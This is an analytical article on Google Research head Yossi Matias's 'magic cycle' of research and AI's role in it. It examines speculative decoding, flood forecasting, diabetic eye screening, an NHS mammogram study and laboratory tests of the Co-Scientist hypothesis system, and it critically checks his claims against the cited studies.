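# Yossi Matias on AI in science and the "magic cycle" of research

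## What Matias means by the magic cycle, and what he says AI does to it

Yossi Matias is a computer scientist and a vice president of Google, where he has led Google Research since 2024. He describes research as a "magic cycle" in which real-world problems prompt research, people apply the results, and applying them reveals new problems to study. In essays, company posts and interviews, he has argued that artificial intelligence is speeding up this cycle and will make scientists more capable without reducing their number.

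Matias has worked at Google for about two decades. According to his official biography, Google Research's *Yossi Matias*, he helped lead Google Search for more than ten years, working on Autocomplete and Google Trends, and founded the company's centre in Israel. Earlier he taught at Tel Aviv University and did research at Bell Labs. He received the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, for work on streaming algorithms, which keep a short running summary of data too large to store or re-read. That theory came from the practical problem of handling what were then the world's largest data warehouses, so his own best-known work follows the pattern he now recommends to others.

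Google's flagship AI models are the responsibility of Google DeepMind, which runs Gemini, rather than Google Research. In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved the teams that build such models into Google DeepMind, in a staff memo titled *Building for our AI future*. Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computers), the foundations of machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. The split was still in place in 2026, when Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over Google DeepMind from Hassabis and oversee both Gemini and frontier AI research. The two organisations share many projects, though, so a success that Matias credits to the magic cycle is often only partly his organisation's. Matias wrote in *Google Research 2025* (2025) that Co-Scientist, a system that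 proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses, came from both organisations and Google's cloud division.

### The steps of the cycle

Matias (2024), in *A golden age for research*, gave the shortest version of the idea, in which "real-world challenges motivate new foundational and applied research" and the research then does some good in the world. That version does not lead back to new research. He added that step a year later, in remarks at a Google event that Buntz (2025) reported for a trade magazine in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*. Researchers begin with a real-world problem, solve it, publish the solution "for validation and peer review" and apply it, and the application raises new questions. In December 2025 Matias added that use also produces new data.

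Tech Brew's December 2024 interview, *This Google exec says we're in a 'golden age' of tech research*, contains the clearest example of how a product can lead back to research. Matias had led the development of SOS Alerts, a Google service that gives people practical information soon after an earthquake or an attack, often within the hour. While running it, his team found that nobody had useful information to pass on about floods and wildfires. Experts told him that floods involved too many variables to predict. That gap in the service became a research problem, and he now regularly uses flood forecasting to illustrate the whole cycle.

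Publication in this scheme includes both peer review and validation. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's methods and reasoning are sound. Validation means testing whether a hypothesis or prediction is true, by experiment, measurement or proof. A paper can pass peer review before its most interesting prediction has been tested, and this may become common with AI-generated hypotheses.

Matias uses "magic cycle" loosely. He told the audience in October 2025 that real-world problems motivate all of Google Research's projects, but two months later he listed "curiosity-driven" research among its work. In the opening summary of his *Google Research* (2025), the cycle starts with fundamental research. Tech Brew's interviewer took the phrase to mean the time between a finding and its use. The definition is so broad that almost any successful project fits it somewhere, and it is hard to imagine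 evidence that would count against the cycle itself.

The claims he attaches to it are easier to test. He says that research reaches people through products and public services, that the time between research and use is shrinking, that AI tools speed up research itself, and that AI will create a need for more researchers. He is the executive responsible for the work, and he often makes these claims in posts that accompany company events and mostly list successes. He can be franker in interviews. He told Tech Brew that earthquake prediction, which his teams also tried, had progressed much less than flood forecasting.

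### Research that reaches people

Matias argues mainly from past examples. Google's founders built the company from their 1998 research paper, which described a search engine that ranked web pages with a method called PageRank. Google Research later invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Matias told Tech Brew that he chooses projects by weighing how much a success would matter against what his teams can do.

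Some results then go into Google's own products, while others are applied through outside partners such as health services, airlines and United Nations agencies. Matias said Google had worked with more than 1,000 research institutions since 2005. Both uses fit the mission statement of Google Research, which promises breakthroughs that benefit "society, businesses, and Google products".

But his examples differ in how close they are to public use. In the 2024 essay he cited flood warnings that people already received and a trial with American Airlines that cut contrails, the heat-trapping cloud trails behind aircraft, by 54%. He also cited an analysis of how cargo shippers "could" double their profit with 15% fewer ships, and FireSat, a set of wildfire-spotting satellites that had not yet launched. The first FireSat satellite launched in 2025, and the full system needs more than 50. Matias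 calls all of this impact, so anyone checking the claim has to separate the services in use from the trials and the calculations.

### A shorter interval

Matias wrote in 2024 that Google can now put new technology to work "sometimes in a matter of months". When Tech Brew asked him why that December, he said that better technology lets teams bring ideas together quickly. He also said that schools and even hospitals, which he called traditionally slow to change, had become eager to adopt AI, and that engineers had learned to build systems that can take in new technology as it arrives.

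His explanation had changed by the following autumn. In *Accelerating the magic cycle of research breakthroughs and real-world applications*, Matias (2025) credited more powerful models, open platforms and new "agentic" tools. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, which plans and carries out several steps by itself. He no longer listed the eagerness of schools and hospitals as a factor, and all the factors he did list were on the research side.

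He gives no figures for the interval, such as an average or a comparison between decades. He also says only "sometimes", so a few quick projects would be enough to make his claim true. Several of his examples are slow. In *The Googler Building AI for Scientific Discovery*, an interview for Business Insider, Barr (2026) asked him about curing cancer, and Matias brought up a study with Britain's National Health Service in which AI acted as a second reader of mammograms. He said the AI caught 25% of the cancers that human readers had missed and could save doctors 40% of their time. The technology in that study was already five years old, and the health system still had to work out how to use it. "It takes time, it takes effort," he said. Quantum computing is taking even longer. The physics goes back to the 1980s, and in October 2025 Matias hoped for the first practical applications within five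 years.

The cycle has two intervals, one from a problem to a result and one from the result to its use. Better models and research agents mostly affect the first. The second depends on regulators, budgets and working habits, except where Google owns the product and can decide when to release it. The cycle could therefore be accelerating for a feature in Search but not for a cancer test, and Matias does not distinguish between these cases in his general statements.

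### AI as a research tool

Matias begins his account of how AI speeds up research with reading. In CTech's *Head of Google Research*, an interview after Google's May 2026 developer conference, he said that a question may touch 100,000 articles, far more than anyone can read, and that some of the useful ones are in neighbouring fields where the researcher would never look. He argued that universities train people to go deep in narrow specialities, but many of the largest advances come from connecting them. He therefore described Co-Scientist as "a kind of polymath in your pocket".

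He also argues that AI can save researchers time. He told Barr that a search for a new drug starts from a hypothesis about what might work, and that a weak one can waste years. A system that generates many hypotheses and ranks them well should help laboratories find promising ones sooner. Researchers may then spend weeks or months building and tuning computer models to examine a hypothesis. To shorten this work, he looks to ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), which writes scientific software and improves it by searching for code that scores well.

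Matias calls the combination of these tools a virtual lab. He expects every scientist, including students, to have one and so be able to run a team that pursues many lines of work at once, even early in their career. Only a small fraction of established scientists can do this now.

Matias (2026), in *A New Era of Discovery*, describes Google's AI tools for the research cycle as of May 2026. Google had just announced Gemini for Science, an experimental suite with one tool each for the literature, hypotheses and computational models. A separate assistant that comments on papers before peer review had processed more than 10,000 of them in trials with leading computer science conferences. A computer can carry out all of these steps using text, data and code. It can't grow cells or treat patients, although in October 2026 Google Research posted about "building blocks for autonomous wet labs",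 meaning laboratories that handle real biological material.

That leaves the word "accelerate" ambiguous. It could mean that research produces ideas faster or that it reaches true findings faster. Matias knows the difference, and he told CTech that the ability to test hypotheses matters more when anyone can generate endless ones. Annalisa Pawlosky of the Co-Scientist team told Buntz that the real challenge is filtering the system's thousands of suggestions.

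### More researchers

In *Google Research Head Yossi Matias*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked whether AI would replace researchers. He considered them a good test case for other workers because their work is unstructured and by definition takes on new problems. Matias replied that the world would need "many more researchers in all disciplines". He said needing fewer would make sense only if scientists had already answered practically all their questions. His example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Finding these shapes used to require people with doctoral training. AlphaFold has now predicted the shapes of hundreds of millions of proteins, and Matias said more people work on proteins than before and study bigger questions.

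This argument has a gap, because a long list of open questions creates demand for research but not necessarily for researchers. That depends on who, or what, can do the work. If AI agents could handle new questions as well as old ones, the questions might be endless and still provide few jobs for people. Hiring also depends on university and company budgets, however much remains to discover. AlphaFold is also a favourable example for the argument, because it solved one well-defined problem and left the rest of the field to humans, whereas the virtual lab is supposed to help at almost every stage. Matias also didn't say how many people work in protein science.

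Matias told CTech that AI systems will solve a whole class of problems for anyone who asks, and that researchers will move on to harder problems "that systems cannot solve alone". His prediction that there will be more researchers depends on there always being enough of these harder problems. He may be right, but this is a forecast about the limits of AI, and the number of unanswered questions doesn't show how many of them AI will be unable to solve alone.

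Matias compared future scientists with the heads of research laboratories, and with junior software engineers who now plan the structure of a program while coding agents write most of it. He told CTech that the virtual lab would do much of the work that researchers and research students do today. People have usually learned scientific judgement by doing that work, and he did not explain how students would otherwise learn the judgement needed to direct a laboratory. Asked whether a researcher would still need a doctorate, he said that more people could take part in advanced research and that education remained extremely important.

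Kantrowitz thought the view might be too optimistic, since some companies already planned to hire less because of AI, and he noted that Matias "has incentive to say that". But he also pointed out that generative AI had not so far caused mass job losses. In nearly every interview, Matias sums up his view by calling AI "an amplifier of human ingenuity". By October 2026, Google Research had used a version of the phrase in the title of a post, *Research@ 2026: 10 ways we're amplifying human ingenuity*.

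### Responsibility and risk

Matias wrote in 2024 that technology is "not automatically beneficial" and that a company cannot "invent it and forget it". The safeguards he named were careful stewardship, work with outside partners, and research on fair algorithms, representative datasets and interpretability (the study of why a model produces the output it does).

By 2026 Matias was putting more weight on verification. He told CTech that researchers who use AI need "strict discipline" because the scientific method lets people around the world rely on one another's results, and "there must be no cracks in it". At the October 2025 event that Buntz covered, Katherine Chou, a vice president at Google Research, had said that AI can produce something profound one moment and nonsense the next. Her remedies were peer review, open data, independent verification and reproducible experiments.

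That October, Matias wrote that AI will bring new ideas to life "with humans at the steering wheel". He did not say which decisions people should keep, or when an agent should stop and ask. The CTech interview took place in a Waymo robotaxi, and when the interviewer asked whether grabbing the wheel would make the car leave its path, Matias answered, "No, it has a lot of safeguards, of course." The role he gives the future scientist is similar to that of a robotaxi passenger, who picks the destination and leaves the driving to the car. The scientist sets the question while agents do much of the work, which is a weaker kind of control than steering.

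In these posts and interviews, Matias does not discuss the risk that someone might use a hypothesis generator to do harm, for instance with a dangerous pathogen, or that agents might pursue goals their users did not intend. In December 2025 he presented a new training method as a step towards "more capable, self-improving AI" and added no caution. The May 2026 post has a paragraph on privacy and a sentence on making AI systems more resilient to "emergent risks and vulnerabilities", but it does not name any.

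The division of labour inside Google may explain part of this. When Pichai moved model building to Google DeepMind in 2024, he also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams there, so Matias may regard the dangers of advanced models as another department's responsibility. But his own organisation helped build Co-Scientist and ERA, so it shares responsibility for questions about their misuse.

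## Systems in use: how research reached products and the public

Matias supports his claim about a shorter interval with individual projects, three of which are old enough for that interval to be measured. Speculative decoding makes language models answer faster, and Google built it into its own products. Flood forecasting is a free public service. Diabetic eye screening had to pass through hospitals and regulators. A fourth project that Matias often cites, an AI system that reads mammograms, has not yet reached routine care.

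### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read all of the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Looking back at speculative decoding*, estimated that this can mean reading about a terabyte per word. A modern chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but the model needs only a few per byte, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. Many tokens are also easy to guess. If a user asks for the square root of 7 and the answer begins "The square root of 7 is", a small model could have copied the 7 from the question, and only the number that follows needs a large model.

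Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used the idle capacity to check guesses. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model evaluates all of them in a single pass, which takes about as long as producing one token the ordinary way. The algorithm keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that fails a test, replaces that one and discards the rest. If every drafted token passes, the large model adds one more. With four drafted tokens, a pass therefore produces between one and five tokens.

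The test compares p, the large model's probability for each drafted token, with q, the small model's probability for the same token. If q is no larger than p, the algorithm keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q.

Suppose the large model would complete "The most well known movie director is" with "Steven" 70% of the time and "Quentin" 30%, while the small model gives each name 50%. Half the time the small model drafts "Steven", and the algorithm always keeps it. The other half it drafts "Quentin", which the algorithm keeps with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so "Quentin" is the output 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the algorithm rejects "Quentin" and substitutes "Steven". This brings "Steven" to 70%, so the output exactly matches the large model's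 probabilities. In general, if the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gives it q, the token comes out as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability p − min(p, q), which add up to p. A poor small model makes generation slower but cannot change the output distribution.

In this example the algorithm accepts 80% of the drafts. If α is the average acceptance rate, γ is the number of drafted tokens, and each draft has the same independent chance of passing, the expected number of tokens per pass is

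(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ

Every pass yields at least one token. A second token requires one accepted draft (probability α), a third requires two in a row (α²), and so on. For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the formula gives (1 − 0.328)/0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Drafting takes time, so the speed-up is slightly smaller. If each run of the small model takes 2% as long as a run of the large one, four drafts add 8% and the speed-up falls to about 3.1. The discarded drafts also increase total arithmetic by about half, so the method only helps when the chip has spare capacity.

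Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, using a draft model with 77 million. Translation ran 2.6 times as fast with ordinary random sampling and 3.4 times as fast when the model always chose the most likely token. A draft model ten times larger predicted tokens more accurately but ran so slowly that the speedups fell to 1.4 and 1.7 times.

The paper appeared in November 2022. Two years later, the same three authors reported that the technique was used in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search, and in other Google products they did not name. It therefore reached products within two years, but they did not say exactly when or how much faster it made any of them. In December 2025, LMSYS's *From research to production* described a variant on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, that attaches a small drafting component to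 the large model and runs two to three times as fast as ordinary decoding. By May 2026, according to Matias, newer techniques built on speculative decoding accounted for the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash, including in the coding platform Antigravity and in AI Studio. One of these techniques drafts several possible continuations at once. In this case, use in products led to further research, as expected in the magic cycle.

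Google owned the products and did not have to retrain anything. Because of the proof, nobody had to run a long study to check whether the answers had got worse.

The starting date is debatable too. Leviathan and colleagues credit a 2018 method that already produced several tokens in parallel, although it needed a specially trained model and worked only when the model always picked the most likely token. Another group's *Speculative Decoding*, from March 2022, also combined a drafting model with a verification step. Counting from 2018, the research took up to six years to reach AI Overviews.

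### Flood forecasting

Google's flood project began in 2017 in the area around Patna, the capital of the Indian state of Bihar, according to Fortune (2020). The first models combined records of past floods, river-level readings and the shape of the terrain. The Science Museum Group reports that Google could provide forecasts for public alerts in 2018, so the first use came about a year after the start, in one region. By 2020 the alerts came up to 48 hours ahead, twice as early as before. Google's *Tracking our progress on flood forecasting* reported that around 80% of its high-risk warnings in one early monsoon season proved right. That figure does not count floods the system missed.

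Expanding to the rest of the world was harder because most rivers have no gauge to measure their flow. Hydrologists normally tune a model to each watershed (the land that drains into a river) using a long record from its gauge. Only a few per cent of watersheds have a gauge, and poor countries have the shortest records. The international hydrology association made prediction in ungauged watersheds its main problem from 2003 to 2012 and reported little progress at the end.

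In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained one model on data from thousands of rivers. The model is a long short-term memory network, a kind of neural network for sequences. It uses the past year's weather, the weather forecast for the coming week and geographical data about the watershed to predict the river's flow for each of the next seven days. Because it is trained on many rivers, it can learn how different kinds of land turn rain into flow. It can then forecast the flow of a river with no gauge, since weather data and maps exist for that river too.

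The researchers tested the model using 5,680 gauges, repeatedly hiding some of them during training. They then scored its predictions for the hidden rivers, in years that were also missing from the training data, and compared it with GloFAS, the European system that was then the state of the art for global forecasts. GloFAS had an advantage because its operators had calibrated it on some of the rivers in the test. Some of the co-authors worked for the European weather centre that runs GloFAS, which makes an unfair choice of rival less likely.

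The model's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day, for floods of a size that comes once a year, once in two years and once in five. It scored better than GloFAS at 70% of gauges for two-year floods, but at only 49% for ten-year floods. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of floods that the model caught, and equals 1 for a perfect forecaster. For five-year floods, the model's average score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the southwest Pacific, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for GloFAS. This was a clear improvement on GloFAS, but the scores were still modest, which means the model missed many floods or raised many false alarms.

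When the paper came out in March 2024, Google was already publishing flood forecasts for more than 80 countries (Matias, 2024, *How we are using AI for reliable flood forecasting*). It had taken about seven years to expand from one Indian region to a global service. In October 2025, Matias wrote that forecasts of significant river floods covered over 2 billion people in 150 countries, up from 700 million in 100. The figure was the same in May 2026, but by then Google had added forecasts of flash floods in cities. Researchers had lacked data to train a model on these floods, so they used Gemini to extract 2.6 million records from 20 years of news reports.

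### From coverage to warnings

The figure of 2 billion is the number of people who live where Google publishes flood forecasts. Far fewer will face a flood in a given year, and fewer still will receive a correct warning in time and be able to act on it. In Bihar, where the project began, few people own the smartphones needed to receive alerts, according to IDinsight, a research organisation that supported a field study there. In 2021 Google and a local charity, Yuganter, therefore set up a network of volunteers to pass on the warnings. Yale University's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* describes a villager in Bihar, Jogender Yadav, who received no warning before a flood in 2022.

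Two economists, Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande, designed a randomised trial in Bihar to find out whether the warnings help. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2025) describes a design that randomly selects which panchayats (local councils) receive the alerts, some of them through volunteers who inform households. The trial covers 319 panchayats of two to five villages each, in twelve flood-prone districts, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. J-PAL describes the trial as under way in partnership with Google. The researchers are measuring how households prepare and respond, and then their income, illness and deaths after a flood. The results would show far more about the benefit to the public than another rise in coverage would.

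Aid organisations can also use the forecasts without relying on anyone's phone. The Xylom reported that the charity GiveDirectly planned to use Google's forecasts in Bangladesh, check them against local river gauges and warn farmers four days ahead. The charity would start helping a village when the forecast showed more than half of it flooding. In a similar project in Nigeria, it gave cash to 4,463 people before floods in August 2024, and many of them spent it on improving their farms. The project showed that aid can arrive before a flood, but not how much damage the aid prevented.

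Nearing and colleagues cite estimates that early warning systems can cut flood deaths by up to 43% and economic costs by 35–50%. Those estimates come from earlier work on warning systems in general, and there is no evidence for applying them to Google's figure of 2 billion people. The systems studied may have reached people more reliably than a phone alert does in Bihar.

### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment can prevent much of the harm. In 2016 Google researchers published a paper in the medical journal JAMA on using machine learning to detect this damage in photographs of the retina. Katherine Chou said at Google's October 2025 event, which Buntz covered, that Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, a leading Thai ophthalmologist, contacted the team right after reading the paper. Thailand had only about 1 to 1.5 eye specialists per 100,000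 people, and many provinces had fewer.

A Google team went to Bangkok in 2017 to meet him, the health ministry and the Thai drug regulator. The collaborators then ran a study that used the AI in the real care of about 8,000 patients, and carried out economic studies for regulators and insurers. Thailand's national screening programme adopted the system, and Aravind Eye Care used the same approach in India. CTech quotes Matias describing a visit to a Bangkok clinic about two and a half years before the interview, where patients sat in front of a machine and had a diagnosis within two minutes.

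By October 2025 the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. This count is much stronger evidence of use than a coverage figure, because each screening involved a patient. It does not measure how many people received treatment afterwards or kept their sight.

Chou linked the limited adoption in the United States to regulation, payment and workflow. She expected "huge impact" in two to three years, more than a decade after the paper.

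### The mammogram figure

Matias repeated to CTech his claim that AI had caught 25% of the cancers missed by human readers in the National Health Service (NHS) study. The study does report that figure, but for the AI working alone on old images. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women, most of whom had attended screening in 2015 or 2016, and checked which women had developed cancer within 39 months. The AI flagged about 84 (25%) of the 336 cancers that were found between screening rounds after an all-clear, but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those it flagged. It also recalled 6.5% of all the women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader.

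In British breast screening, two readers assess each case, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements and in some centres reviews every recall. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens to the AI's extra finds at arbitration. The researchers replaced the second reader with the AI on past cases from two London centres and asked 22 specialists to arbitrate. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% when both readers were human. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% (12 cancers) with the AI and 5.9% (8 cancers) with two human readers. The researchers concluded that using the AI this way did not lead to earlier detection.

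The specialists had reasons to overrule the AI. In about half of the cancers they dismissed after a correct AI recall, the system had not marked the right place. They also correctly rejected 2,307 of its false alarms. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations and the use of earlier mammograms could lead specialists to accept more of the AI's correct recalls.

Matias's other figure, a 40% saving in doctors' time, matches this second study, which assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. That saving therefore comes from a workflow in which most of the extra cancers were ultimately missed. *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (Matias and Shetty, 2026) had more carefully described the AI's "potential" to detect 25% of such cancers. In his later interview, Matias dropped that word and presented the 25% as a result of second reading.

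Kelly and colleagues also ran the system live at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, in the background and without affecting anyone's care. It initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall at the two services involved, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had set its threshold on images from 2016, and both the machines and the readers' habits had changed since. Raising the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. There were also practical obstacles: eight of the nine services the team interviewed used paper workflows, the national software could not automatically record an AI's result, and national rules required two human readers.

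### Timing the cycle

| Project | Start | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Paper, November 2022 | In AI Overviews by December 2024 | Two years at most |
| Flood alerts, Patna region | Project start, 2017 | Public alerts, 2018 | About one year |
| Flood forecasts, worldwide | Project start, 2017 | Over 80 countries by March 2024 | About seven years |
| Eye screening | Paper, 2016 | Over 600,000 screenings by October 2025 | About nine years |

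These records show that Google's research reaches people, sometimes quickly, but they are poor evidence that it does so faster than before. The Patna alerts had the shortest interval in the table, and they began years before the research agents that Matias now credits with speeding up the cycle. Speculative decoding reached use much faster than eye screening, but it was a change to Google's own software, while eye screening is a medical test. The mammogram reader is a closer comparison with eye screening. Matias said its technology was already five years old, and it had still not entered routine NHS care when the two studies appeared in March 2026.

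Google also chose which projects to present, and a list of successes makes recent research look fast even if the pace has not changed. A project that began in 2016 had ten years to earn a place on a 2026 list, but one that began in 2024 had only two, so the slower projects from 2024 are missing. To measure the trend, Google would have to publish the starting dates of all its projects in a given field, including those that never reached anyone, and count how many from each starting year were in use after the same number of years.

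## Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses

Flood forecasting and eye screening show how long a finished result can take to reach people. Co-Scientist is used at an earlier stage of the cycle, when researchers have a problem and need an idea worth testing. Google released a preprint about it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in May 2026 with Matias among the authors. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes the system and reports three tests of its hypotheses in biomedical laboratories.

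### How the system produces a hypothesis

A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as which experimental methods are available. A Supervisor agent divides the work among six kinds of specialised agent, all running on Google's Gemini model. The Generation agent searches the literature and simulates scientific debates to produce hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews each one for plausibility and novelty, as a peer reviewer would. The Proximity agent identifies closely related hypotheses, and the Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. The Evolution agent refines the best ones or merges several into one. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in which hypotheses won and lost these comparisons and passes them back to the other agents, and the cycle repeats. The scientist can add criticisms or ideas during the process.

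The developers tested how much each part of Co-Scientist contributes. Without a search tool, the Reflection agent let through hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. The Ranking agent judged better when it had to debate each comparison, partly because the order in which it read the two hypotheses influenced it less.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every player has a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected result of a match. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

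1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. With 32 points at stake, a typical setting in chess, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing. In Co-Scientist, the players are hypotheses, and a language model decides which one wins.

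### Why a high rating is not evidence of truth

Gottweis and colleagues ran 203 research goals through the system and sorted each run's hypotheses by when they appeared. Later hypotheses had higher Elo ratings, which the developers read as a sign that quality improves with more computing time. But the ratings use no experimental results. They record how often the judge, Gemini, picked one hypothesis over others in the same tournament, and it can pick a false hypothesis with a persuasive rationale over a true one. The Evolution agent builds new hypotheses from earlier winners, and the Meta-review agent passes on what the judge favored, so ratings would rise even if the system were only getting better at producing hypotheses that Gemini picks.

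The developers found that higher-rated responses to graduate-level science questions with known answers were more often correct. It is much less clear whether this holds for unanswered questions, which Co-Scientist is meant to address.

The same caution applies to the finding that Co-Scientist outperformed human experts. Seven biomedical researchers set 15 hard problems and wrote their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses scored higher than those guesses and the output of five language models, but the score was again the system's own Elo rating. Two newer models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing.

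Human judges were less decisive. For 11 of the 15 problems, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had produced each one. Gottweis and colleagues report that Co-Scientist came first, with a mean rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, a difference of about one and a half places in total over the 11 problems. Co-Scientist's hypotheses also scored highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). The developers call the evaluation small and say that reliable conclusions need further studies.

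### Leukaemia

The aim of the first laboratory test was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer that often comes back after treatment. Doctors already know how safe an approved drug is, which can save years of development.

Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. For leukaemia, the team showed Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates to cancer specialists, who picked five for testing. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

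None of the three successes was a new idea, since each already had some evidence behind it in this disease. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had reached a phase II trial, where it did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted or returned after heavy treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, it identified frail, heavily treated patients as the best suited to the drug, because binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. That may be a good reason to prefer it to other drugs, but these patients resemble those it did little for in the trial.

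The team then gave Co-Scientist the harder task of finding drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. It received no human feedback or outside data while it worked, but specialists again reviewed the list and chose the top three candidates. Only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated the novelty of its idea as moderate. No regulator has approved KIRA6, which is a research compound, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

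The team measured a drug's strength by its IC50, the concentration that halves a measured response, here the survival or growth of the cells. A lower IC50 means a stronger effect. They tested KIRA6 on four leukaemia cell lines and on TK6, a control line of blood cells without leukaemia. Concentrations are in nanomolar (nM).

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
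| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | about 5 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | about 10 times less sensitive |

A cancer drug needs a dose that harms the cancer and spares other cells. KIRA6 has such a dose for KG-1a, and Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between the doses that harm KG-1a and the control cells. For HL-60 and MOLM-13, a dose strong enough to halve the leukaemia cells would do even more damage to the control cells. The developers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This new hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests mainly on one cell line, and they would have to test it on others.

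The two failures are also less clear-cut than they look. The paper reports that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on MOLM-13, the cell line that KIRA6 also affected least. Judged on that line alone, KIRA6 would have looked like a weak candidate.

Co-Scientist also proposed combinations of drugs. Testing every combination is impractical because the number grows quickly with each drug added. Two drugs are synergistic if they have more effect together than their separate effects would predict. To calculate the combination index, a common measure of synergy, researchers divide the dose of each drug in the mixture by the dose that would achieve the same effect alone, then add the two fractions. If 10 units of either drug alone would kill half the cells, and 3 units of one with 4 of the other do the same, the index is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. An index below 1 means the drugs are synergistic,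 and an index above 1 means they have less effect together than predicted.

The team tested seven of the proposed combinations on two cell lines. In MOLM-13, the drugs mostly reinforced one another. In KG-1a, which has a mutation linked to chemotherapy resistance, they sometimes reinforced and sometimes counteracted one another. A doctor would therefore need to know which patients resemble which cell line, but the developers say they have not yet worked out why the two cell lines responded differently.

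The success rates of three in five and one in three are hard to judge because many compounds stop cancer cells growing in a dish, and the researchers did not report testing a comparison group of drugs chosen some other way. Specialists also chose which candidates to test, so they deserve part of the credit for any success.

Another Google system, C2S-Scale, has also produced a cancer hypothesis. The model, trained on data from single cells, predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system when a little interferon (an immune signal) was already present. In October 2025 Google and Yale University reported that laboratory tests on human cells had confirmed the effect.

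### Liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford University School of Medicine, ran a test that included a comparison. Liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, has few treatments. His laboratory studies it in organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human liver cells grown from stem cells, and uses a signalling molecule called TGF-beta to cause scarring in them. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) reports whether each of 14 drugs reduced scarring in these organoids and whether it was toxic.

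In a single, carefully written prompt, Peltz specified the organoids and asked Co-Scientist to search epigenomic mechanisms, the chemical changes that affect how active a gene is without altering its DNA sequence. Co-Scientist proposed three drug targets: a family of enzymes called HDACs, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 reduced scarring, but those against DNMT1 did not, and one of the DNMT1 drugs was too toxic for further study.

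Peltz himself also picked two targets with more published support. Drugs against these two did not reduce the scarring, according to *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025). To Dolan, the result suggests that the AI could find treatments that human researchers might have missed.

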